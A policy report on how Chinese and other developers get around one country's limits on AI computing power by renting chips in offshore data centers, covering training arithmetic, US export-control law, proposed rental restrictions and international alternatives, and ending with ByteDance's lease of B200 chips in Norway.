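# Offshore training and remote cloud access as ways around one country's limits on computing power

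## How a limit on computing power in one country can be met in another

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make their most capable models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and governments have begun to restrict that computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A government could instead cap the computing power that its own developers may use. Both are unilateral limits, set by one country alone, and neither covers every data center abroad. A developer short of computing power at home can own or rent chips in a host country, meaning one whose data centers supply developers based elsewhere. If it rents them by remote access, its engineers log in over a network and run their own software. This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). According to Tan (2026),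 in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in this way, on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights start as random numbers. In training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of words. Each adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Most of these can be done at the same time, so developers spread them over thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time.

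Its size is the total number of operations, which comes from four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most calculations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the developer gets. It is always below one because chips are idle part of the time while data arrives, other chips finish their work, or a technician replaces a broken part.

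Ten thousand H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard for comparison, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation. Each chip has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶.

Fewer chips can do the same job in more time. Five thousand would take 180 days, and 2,500 would take about a year. So a government that cuts a developer's chips to a quarter delays this particular model but doesn't prevent it, though the developer also loses whatever else those chips could have been doing. xAI's Colossus data center held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the closely related H200s and 30,000 newer chips in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington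 think tank. The 200,000 older chips could finish the example run in four and a half days if utilisation held up at that size, which it might not.

### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

Chips differ in speed, and a single chip also does arithmetic at different speeds depending on how many bits it uses to store each number. It can use 16 bits or 8, and the newest chips can also use 4. Fewer bits mean faster arithmetic and usually more rounding error. A rule that counted raw operations per second would therefore give a different figure for the same chip in each format.

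US export rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP can be worked out from its hardware, as the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood does in *peak FLOPS*. The chip has 528 tensor cores, small units for matrix arithmetic, and each does 1,024 operations per clock tick, for a total of 540,672. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, that is about 989.4 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Multiplying 989.4 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations, 1,978.9 trillion a second, so its TPP is the same.

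NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, double the figure above. The asterisk beside the number refers to "sparsity", a technique in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. As Lockwood points out, the chip does no extra arithmetic. TPP counts the dense speed, which is the speed without skipping, so anyone calculating TPP from the datasheet has to halve the listed number first.

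According to IFP, the H100 and H200 both exceed the export-control thresholds on TPP by almost ten times, which puts the lowest threshold near 1,600. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, allowed case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200, provided their memory was not too fast. BIS also adds up TPP across whole sites. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million, or about 760 H100s at a TPP of 15,800 each, according to the figure in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

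That last step is the idea behind the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would supply a given amount of computing power. At Colossus, each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor as the H100, with more and better memory. IFP puts the older chips at over 70 percent of the site's total, so Colossus as a whole came to somewhat under 290,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gives a cumulative worldwide total of more than 15 million.

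Totals like these are rough estimates. Chip sellers seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly divides revenue by an estimated price. For Nvidia, the best-documented seller, this method gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips up to October 2025, about 15 percent below the chief executive's figure of 3 million. The error may be larger for other sellers.

Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents also has two limitations. First, IFP notes that a B300, the top Blackwell chip, runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while an H100 cannot calculate in 4 bits, so the number of H100s a B300 equals depends on which format developers use. Second, the unit measures processing speed, which is usually the bottleneck in training. When a finished model answers users, the bottleneck is more often the speed of the chip's memory. An H200 is better than an H100 at that work but still counts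 as exactly one H100.

Rented chips can be counted under the firm that uses them or the firm that owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the computing power a developer uses from the computing power it owns. A developer that rents all its computing power would be counted as owning none.

### A cap at home and an export control abroad

A country acting alone can cap the computing power its own developers use, or it can control exports of chips. Under a cap, the government can inspect a domestic developer, fine it, or prosecute its managers, but it may have no authority over the chips in someone else's data center. Export controls apply to the hardware because the government's inspectors can't reach a foreign developer, but the government can refuse to let chips be exported to it.

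The ways around a cap also differ from those around an export control. Under a cap, the developer might train abroad through a subsidiary, unless the law also applies there, or move its headquarters. It might also stay and comply while a foreign rival does the work instead. Under an export control, the developer doesn't need to move. It only needs to find and use chips that were lawfully supplied to someone else.

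The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover American-made items anywhere in the world, along with some foreign-made items that contain American parts or are made using American technology. An Nvidia chip in Malaysia is still under US rules, and its owner may need a licence to transfer it. For most of the period since 2022, though, the owner could let a Chinese company use the chip remotely without a licence.

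### Why renting out a chip was not exporting it

Remote access can get around export controls because they were designed to regulate movement, and a chip rented through the cloud doesn't move to the customer. Villasenor's *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (2016) notes that jurisdiction depends on location, and privacy and security on access, while export control "primarily addresses movement". According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the EAR's definition of "export" dates from a time when goods were physically shipped and customers kept machines on their own premises.

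In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that selling computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the customer then exported the results, the customer was responsible, because it got the main benefit. Since the service was outside the regulations, the provider also did not have to ask the customer's nationality.

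There were exceptions to this. Sending the customer controlled software or non-public technical manuals counted as exporting them. A US provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that it would.

The regulations already restricted remote use in one case. A licence exception let companies ship powerful computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no access to them, physical or "computational". But a cloud shifts its work among many machines, and the company argued that nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. In its 2009 reply, BIS agreed that the condition was impractical for clouds and held that it did not apply where no one could identify the individual system.

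Two later opinions built on the first. Under the second of these, from 2014, a customer who uses software in the cloud without downloading it does not receive an export. Latham & Watkins credits that opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, so businesses already relied on this reading by the time anyone wanted to change it.

In 2022 the United States barred certain chips from going to China because of what people could compute with them, but it did not restrict the computing itself. In 2023 BIS began requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. This requirement applies wherever the company's data center is, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced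 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains. The rules therefore treated owning chips differently from renting them. A supplier needed a licence to deliver a rack of H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same rack and rent it to that subsidiary.

BIS qualified this in 2025, warning that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence where the model might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes this as an exception, since BIS had historically not broadly regulated mere remote access. The November 2026 rule went much further, but the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that it narrows the 2009 reading without wholly overturning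 it.

### Renting in a third country and renting inside the United States

A Chinese developer could rent American chips in two kinds of places, and the law treats them differently in a way that may seem backwards.

When chips are exported to a data center in a third country, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence and attach conditions, including limits on who may use the chips afterwards. According to Tan, BIS had this authority for years and chose not to use it. BIS has few tools to restrict remote access to a data center in the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is a domestic sale, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS that authority by bringing remote access itself under export control law.

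On that reading, export law gave the US government more power over a rented chip in Johor than over one in its own territory. But the government has other powers inside the United States, where officials can more easily find out what a customer is doing and surveillance law lets them collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers. Tan thinks these powers are the most likely reason Chinese companies prefer third countries, but concedes that much less is known about how much they rent in the United States. Closing only the foreign route could push some of the business to American data centers.

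### What moves easily and what does not

Training is unusually easy to move for an industrial process because the data it takes in and the file it produces are both small by the standards of modern networks. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry that in a little over 13 hours, and it fits on a few hard disks in a suitcase. A finished model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which the same line could send home in under half an hour.

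Engineers working from another continent may wait a fraction of a second longer for each command to register, which matters little in a job that lasts three months. US law also does little to restrict the transfer of the trained model's weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for those weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

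Electricity is much harder to move. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 10,000 chips in the example need up to 7 megawatts and the 200,000 older chips at Colossus need up to 140 megawatts, before any cooling. IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* describes access to electricity as an increasingly binding limit on computing power in the United States. A user of 200 megawatts or more there has typically waited at least five years for a grid connection, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. Spare power is therefore a real selling point for a host country, and friendly relations can't make up for a lack of it.

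The chips also have to be close together, because they constantly exchange partial results during training. An H100 can send data to its neighbours at 450 gigabytes a second, according to the specifications Lockwood collects. That is 360 times the speed of the 10-gigabit line that was fast enough for the training data. A developer therefore cannot replace one large cluster by renting a few chips from each of a thousand small providers, at least not for an ordinary training run. Splitting a run among several large clusters is more practical, and Tan lists it among the ways a renter could hide how much computing power it is using in total.

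Researchers can stay in their home country, but someone on site has to replace failed parts and keep the cooling running. If the computing is rented, the provider employs the on-site workers.

Serving users depends on location more than other parts of the business do, because a signal through optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. Someone reading a chatbot's answer will hardly notice the delay, but it can be far too long for a machine that has to react to its surroundings. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples of uses that still require physical possession of chips. A limit on computing power may still constrain such uses even if developers can get around it by training models remotely.

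### Leakage and regional overhang

Two quantities follow from all this. The first is leakage, a word economists already use for emissions that move abroad when one country taxes carbon. Here it is a ratio:

leakage = computing power that reappears beyond the limit's reach because of the limit ÷ computing power that the limit removed

Suppose an export control stops a country's developers from buying 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they rent 30,000 abroad. If they rent all 30,000 because of the control, leakage is 30 percent, and they are still 70,000 short. If they would have rented 10,000 of those anyway to serve customers there, only 20,000 are due to the control, and leakage is 20 percent. Rental contracts show how much developers rented, but not how much they would have rented without the control, so any leakage figure is partly a guess.

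For a cap at home, the numerator also includes any computing power that foreign rivals gain by buying chips that developers under the cap stop buying. That computing power has reappeared where the cap does not apply, even though no developer moved.

Regional overhang is computing power available in a region well beyond what the models trained with it so far have used, whether or not any limit applies. For example, a region might have 300,000 H100-equivalents, but its largest model came from the example run, on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Most of the chips have been used to answer users' questions or run other companies' smaller jobs. If one developer gained access to all of them for the same 90 days, at the same utilisation, it could train a model with 30 times as many operations, about 9 × 10²⁶. Nobody would have to build or import anything first, so an outsider who judged the region by its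 past models would get little warning.

Leakage and overhang can occur separately. Renters who run every chip at full capacity on the largest models they can train produce leakage but hardly any overhang. A country that builds data centers only for its own banks and phone users may have a large overhang and no leakage. How much of an overhang is usable depends on things that are hard to change, such as where the chips are, how they are connected and who owns them. For example, 300,000 chips in one connected cluster are more usable than the same number spread across sixty buildings with twenty owners.

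## Three views on what to do about computing done abroad

Some people conclude from this gap between owning and renting chips that the United States should control rentals the way it controls sales. Others would let Chinese companies keep renting and would sell chips widely to friendly countries. They argue that a company can cut off a customer who rents chips but can't take back chips it has sold, and that American companies should supply the world's data centers before Chinese ones do. A third group doubts that one country can enforce a limit alone, and wants governments to agree on limits or manufacturers to build them into the chips.

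The US government has argued both sides of the rental question. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, argued for much of that year that American chips should spread. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS, under the same president, issued the remote-access rule so that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

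### Extending the limits to rented chips

The House of Representatives debated the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, and the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) prints the speeches. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, made the main argument: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, said export controls are "only as strong as the weakest link". Nobody spoke against the bill. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish advocacy group, lists sponsors ranging from Senator Tom Cotton on the right to Representative Jasmine Crockett on the left.

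The argument depends on what the controls are for. If it's dangerous for a Chinese developer to have 10,000 H100s for 90 days, it hardly matters whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, gave the House examples of the uses he feared: surveillance with spyware or biometric identification, training models that help with weapons of mass destruction or automated cyberattacks, and access to tools for offensive hacking. A developer could do the computing for any of these on rented chips in another country.

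Supporters also argue that a civilian tenant in China may not stay civilian. In February 2026 Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and two other advocates wrote to Senate leaders in support of the bill, saying that Chinese policy moves commercial AI into military use quickly (ARI 2026). Their best evidence is a Georgetown University study of thousands of AI-related contracts from the Chinese army, in which close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A cloud provider that screened its tenants for obvious military links could miss many of those suppliers. But the letter doesn't show how many of them rent American chips.

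There is also an economic argument for restrictions. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who introduced the Senate version with Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, tied the bill to American economic competitiveness in a press release from McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). As Tan lays out the argument, Chinese developers who rent the best American chips can match American models sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, and then take American developers' customers. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar point about sales, telling the Commerce Department that selling China chips even moderately better than its own would undermine American companies that develop AI and supply computing power.

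The same committee wants China to stay dependent on American hardware, and thinks that some direct sales help with that. Only a narrow range of chips fits this aim, because they must be good enough for Chinese firms to want but hardly better than what China can make. Unrestricted rentals give Chinese firms the use of Nvidia's newest chips, which are far above that range.

Restricting rentals could also give the United States more bargaining power. Tan points out that the Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, partly by suspending some newly expanded export controls. But offering a chip licence helps in bargaining only if the other side wants the chip. Beijing's response to the offer of H200s has been lukewarm, and one reason may be that Chinese companies could already rent something better. If they couldn't, a licence for an H200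 would be worth more. Some supporters think the legal authority to restrict rentals would be useful as a threat even if BIS never used it.

The objection to this is that a threat loses its value once it is carried out. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever the government can pull only once, and using it early could give up future leverage for a small gain now. This objection seems too strong for a licensing rule, because BIS can still grant or refuse each licence and can trade leniency for something else. It applies better to an outright ban.

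McCormick described the legal gap too broadly when he said developers could train on chips under US jurisdiction while BIS "has no authority to require a license". That was true of chips inside the United States, but BIS already had authority over chips exported to foreign data centers, and it issued its rule in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate. The press release's example of what the bill would do, a Chinese firm renting a cluster in an overseas data center, is the case where BIS least needed the bill.

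The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but thinks the Senate version is too narrow. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, that version covers only infrastructure as a service, so a company that couldn't rent raw chips could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. IAPS would cover those platforms too. Extending the bill to finished software could give BIS power over who uses American AI models, and IAPS wants Congress to set the terms carefully if it grants that power.

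### Whether anyone can enforce a limit on renting

The practical objection is that large customers can pass for small ones. If a customer can split a training run on 10,000 H100s across ten clusters of 1,000, a rule that applies only to rentals of 10,000 misses all of them. The regulator then has to lower the threshold to 1,000. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report this worry from an export-control working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

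A lower threshold affects more people who have done nothing wrong. To spot one customer behind ten accounts, a cloud provider would have to compare when the accounts are used, how they are paid for and how the work on them is organised. Most of the customers under this extra scrutiny would be researchers, startups and ordinary companies. Other members of the working group replied that typical research and commercial jobs use orders of magnitude less computing power than frontier training, so a well-chosen threshold could still spare nearly everyone this scrutiny.

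They are probably right about ordinary customers. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is about 760 H100s, which is already below 1,000 but still a lot of chips for a university laboratory. But a developer who could train across twenty clusters of 500 chips might stay under a limit of that size, and each further split makes training harder but not impossible.

Tan suggests restricting rentals of the kinds of chips that the customer couldn't import, so that providers wouldn't have to inspect workloads. Streaming video and storing company files don't require a Blackwell chip, so most cloud customers wouldn't be affected. The provider would still have to find out who the customer really was, and a shell company or a virtual private network can hide that.

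Closing one route also sends some customers to another. Tang and Tran expect that if renting gets harder while older chips remain obtainable, firms may buy hardware instead, which could increase smuggling. They also expect that if enforcement varies from place to place, customers may move to providers it doesn't reach. These shifts are a reason to doubt that a rental rule would remove access to every chip it covers. They are a weaker reason to oppose the rule, since smuggling adds costs and a risk of prosecution that lawful renting didn't have.

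### Letting restricted firms rent

One of the clearest cases for renting came from people who thought the United States was selling China too much. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposed renting chips to China instead. Once a chip is sold, nobody outside the data center knows who is using it. If an American cloud company keeps the chip, it can check the customer for military connections and cut off access at any time. A renter also has to keep renewing, whereas an owner needs new chips only every three or four years. American companies also get paid for both the chip and the rental.

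An article about chip sales in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, compares selling chips to selling generators, and providing cloud access to supplying electricity. The maker of a generator has no say over what its buyer powers with it, while an electricity company keeps control of the supply and the price.

How far that control extends depends on who rents out the chips. RAND had in mind companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which hold the chips and have to obey American law. But Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* that ByteDance rented from a Malaysian company, Aolani. US officials can't order a Malaysian company to disconnect a customer as easily as they could order Amazon to. Nvidia can't disconnect the customer for them either. Its software shows which country some of its chips are in, but Tang and Tran note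 that the software cannot disable a chip.

American officials and companies do control the next shipment of chips. A neocloud, one of the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, will think hard about keeping a customer if that could mean losing its supply. In November 2026, after the remote-access rule, sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The threat of losing future shipments therefore gives some control over who can rent chips abroad, but a provider that already has all the chips it needs may not care.

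Cutting off a tenant also does nothing about the models it has already trained, which are files the tenant will have copied home. Even in the middle of a run, a cutoff may set the developer back less than it seems, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one if they find chips elsewhere. Being able to cut off a tenant is most useful to a government that knows what is being trained before the training ends.

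Chinese developers' use of American cloud services can also give American agencies intelligence. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability to do so, and American providers are subject to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A provider's billing records alone would show how many chips a customer used and for how long. American agencies would lose this source of intelligence if Chinese developers moved to their own chips at home.

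The intelligence is a real benefit, but tenants can anticipate that it will be collected. If that is why they prefer third countries, as Tan suspects, the argument is strongest for American rentals, which are the least popular. Tang and Tran add that users linked to China have reportedly reached cloud services through intermediaries that hid their identities. A government that valued the intelligence above everything else would close the foreign route and leave the American one open. Tan would rather give BIS authority over both, and considers the value of the intelligence an open question that Congress should examine first.

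### What a ban would do for Chinese chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has complained for years that export controls encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market, Fortune (2025) reported. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that cutting China off from American-designed chips will make it better at making its own. Sacks said on The Hugh Hewitt Show that selling an older Nvidia chip in China takes a sale away from Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, leaving it less money to expand. He also thought the developers who build on American chips were worth keeping.

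Sacks was defending sales of what he called "lagging" chips, and said both parties agreed not to sell China the leading ones. Rentals were supplying the leading ones, so anyone applying his argument to rentals has to drop his exclusion of leading chips. The rest of the argument applies fairly well, since a company that rents Nvidia chips in Johor has less need of Huawei's, and its engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's.

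The usual reply is that China is already trying as hard as it can to develop its own chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese officials have approved some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought domestic ones, under a "70:30" ratio, and have warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They conclude that selling H200s eases China's shortage without changing its plan to replace American technology. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly argues that China is using the relief to gain time to develop its own chips.

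Another question is whether Huawei could fill the gap. McGuire, who signed the letter to the Senate, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the company cannot catch Nvidia. The analyst Gregory Allen told Semafor that Huawei's chips are "lousy" precisely because of export controls, since the first Trump administration had stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for it. Tang and Tran cite estimates that China could buy just under a million H200s under the January 2026 policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year.

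These replies are persuasive about what China's government wants and about the next year or two, but less so about the longer run. Even if the government badly wants its own chip industry, Chinese companies may buy fewer domestic chips while they can rent better ones abroad. Tang and Tran, who are not enthusiastic about selling to China, think each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own hardware and shortens the period in which Americans have any influence over it.

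### Selling widely to friendly countries

Nvidia defends both rentals and wide sales, and says the foreign data centers were never a loophole. In a statement to Zuhair, the company said that the export rules allow clouds outside the controlled countries "by design", that it vets every cloud partner before supplying it, and that, having lost China, "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". Stan reports, however, that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers who rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

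US officials made the same case for exports to friendlier countries. According to a Reuters report by Maccioni, Saba and colleagues, Sacks told an audience in Riyadh that the spread of American chips was no risk at all with a friend like Saudi Arabia. A month later, he defended sales to the Gulf by arguing that restrictions left those countries little choice and would drive them "into the arms of China". *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) quotes him as saying that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost".

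In the same speech, Sacks dismissed the danger of smuggling, arguing that an AI server rack is eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so an inspector can easily check that it's still there. That may answer worries about theft, but it doesn't address renting, since a company in Shanghai can use a rack in Johor every day without moving it.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made the fullest offer to other governments. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he promised financing, technical volunteers and American-built data centers that the partner country would own: "They build it; it's yours." The offer is attractive but hard to reconcile with American control, because a country that owns its data center will expect to choose who uses it. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*,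 observes that the United States is offering this independence on its own terms while many countries are trying to depend on it less.

Tan worries that if using American chips means investigating every customer for the American government, some data center owners may choose Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Their countries might then move toward Chinese technical standards as well. China currently has few AI chips to spare for export, so this is mostly a future risk.

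Selling more chips also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use American models on them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that chip exports currently help Chinese models more. Companies and governments with their own chips often want open models, which they can download, adapt and keep private, and most of the best open models are Chinese. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using America's leading AI platforms are outside the United States. Both claims can be true, since most people use chatbots through somebody else's servers. But for buyers with their own chips, "the American stack" may mean a Chinese model on an Nvidia chip, which benefits Nvidia more than OpenAI.

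### Retaliation

China has already shown that it can retaliate against export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later China, which also objected to American tariffs, announced broad controls on rare earths. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the two governments had agreed by November to suspend both measures, the American one for a year.

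People who want to restrict rentals can say that the truce held and nobody ran out of magnets. But the United States got that truce by giving up, at least for a time, the control it had just introduced, and it could give up a restriction on rentals in the same way.

Fear of retaliation can also weaken enforcement before China does anything. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held off restricting the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it," Trump said, according to ABC News. China has since threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, Stan reports.

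### Limits that countries share, or that manufacturers build into chips

The views above assume that the United States should decide who gets the chips. That works only while other countries depend on American technology, and it doesn't help a government that wants to limit its own developers' computing power but finds them moving the work abroad. If the main countries all had the same limit, developers would gain nothing by moving a training run from one to another.

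The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

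At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would take three days. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be of little use for breaking the ban. Such a ban is far stricter than any export control, and it would stop American developers along with Chinese ones.

A treaty like this needs some way to account for chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could check the snapshots against those records. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so nobody could collect a large number in secret. The inspectors wouldn't need to know who had rented a chip, because they would be checking the training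 run itself.

Simpler hardware already exists, but it detects where a chip is rather than who is using it. Tang and Tran describe location checks that can place a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is useful for finding one smuggled to China but too imprecise to distinguish Johor from neighboring Singapore. More importantly, a chip in Malaysia working for a company in Shenzhen would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. To detect this kind of remote use, the provider or the chip would have to report something about the customer or the work, and the institute's working group was much warier of monitoring workloads.

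The obvious objection to the treaty is that the governments don't want it. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi, arguing that AI can't lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control. The MIRI researchers concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. The treaty also wouldn't work without China, which makes its own chips and could supply countries that stayed out.

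On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

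Neither proposes a cap on computing power. OpenAI's idea has one advantage over a cap in dealing with offshore training, because the limit would apply to the model and a company that trained in Malaysia would face the same limit as at home. Its weakness is that a model's capability is hard to measure, while chips are easy to count. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, wherever they rented computing power.

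### The facts they disagree about

The three views differ partly over values, such as how much to trust the American government with the power to shut off computing abroad, but much of the disagreement is about five questions of fact.

1. How much computing power leaks? IAPS calculates that if China is renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, as reports suggest, its supply of advanced computing power is about 60 percent larger as a result. Sceptics point to individual renters such as INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up with access to 2,300 Blackwell chips, which Tan considers enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train one.

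2. Can providers identify their tenants? Both sides of the rental argument need the answer to be yes. BIS can't refuse a licence for a customer nobody has recognised, and a cloud company can't cut one off. According to Tan, government auditors have found BIS already stretched by checking exports of hardware.

3. Will host countries cooperate? If they won't, an American rule depends entirely on the threat to withhold chips, and that threat gets weaker as Chinese chips improve. A shared limit needs still more from the hosts, because they would have to let inspectors in.

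4. Would developers relocate to escape a cap at home? Chinese companies' rentals say little about this, since a company can rent in Johor without moving its headquarters or its staff. If developers would move, a government has a strong reason to find partners before it caps anyone.

5. Does an overhang build up in the host countries? Selling chips widely puts more of them in places that have never trained a frontier model, and a ban on Chinese tenants could leave some of those chips idle. Whether that is dangerous depends on who could rent them next, and on whether enough of them are in one place for a large training run.

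## How Chinese firms use controlled chips in overseas data centers

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway, from the British AI cloud company Nscale. The deal is one of the best documented of its kind because Nscale wanted to sell shares in New York and had to file its finances with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave reporters filings to work from. For most other offshore deals, reporters have had to rely on leaked documents or anonymous sources.

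### One lease from start to finish

Nscale financed the 2,304 B200s at its own data center with a $105 million loan, according to Dina (2026) in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. That comes to about $46,000 a chip. Macquarie Bank is the agent on the loan agreement, which the parties first signed in June 2025 and restated in September.

The tenant was a Singapore company called Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., which rented chips in Norway under a cloud services contract with a company in the British Nscale group. Neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Spring was a ByteDance subsidiary.

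Spring would have needed a licence to buy the chips because its parent company is Chinese. But it only rented them, and the Financial Times reported that the arrangement was legal.

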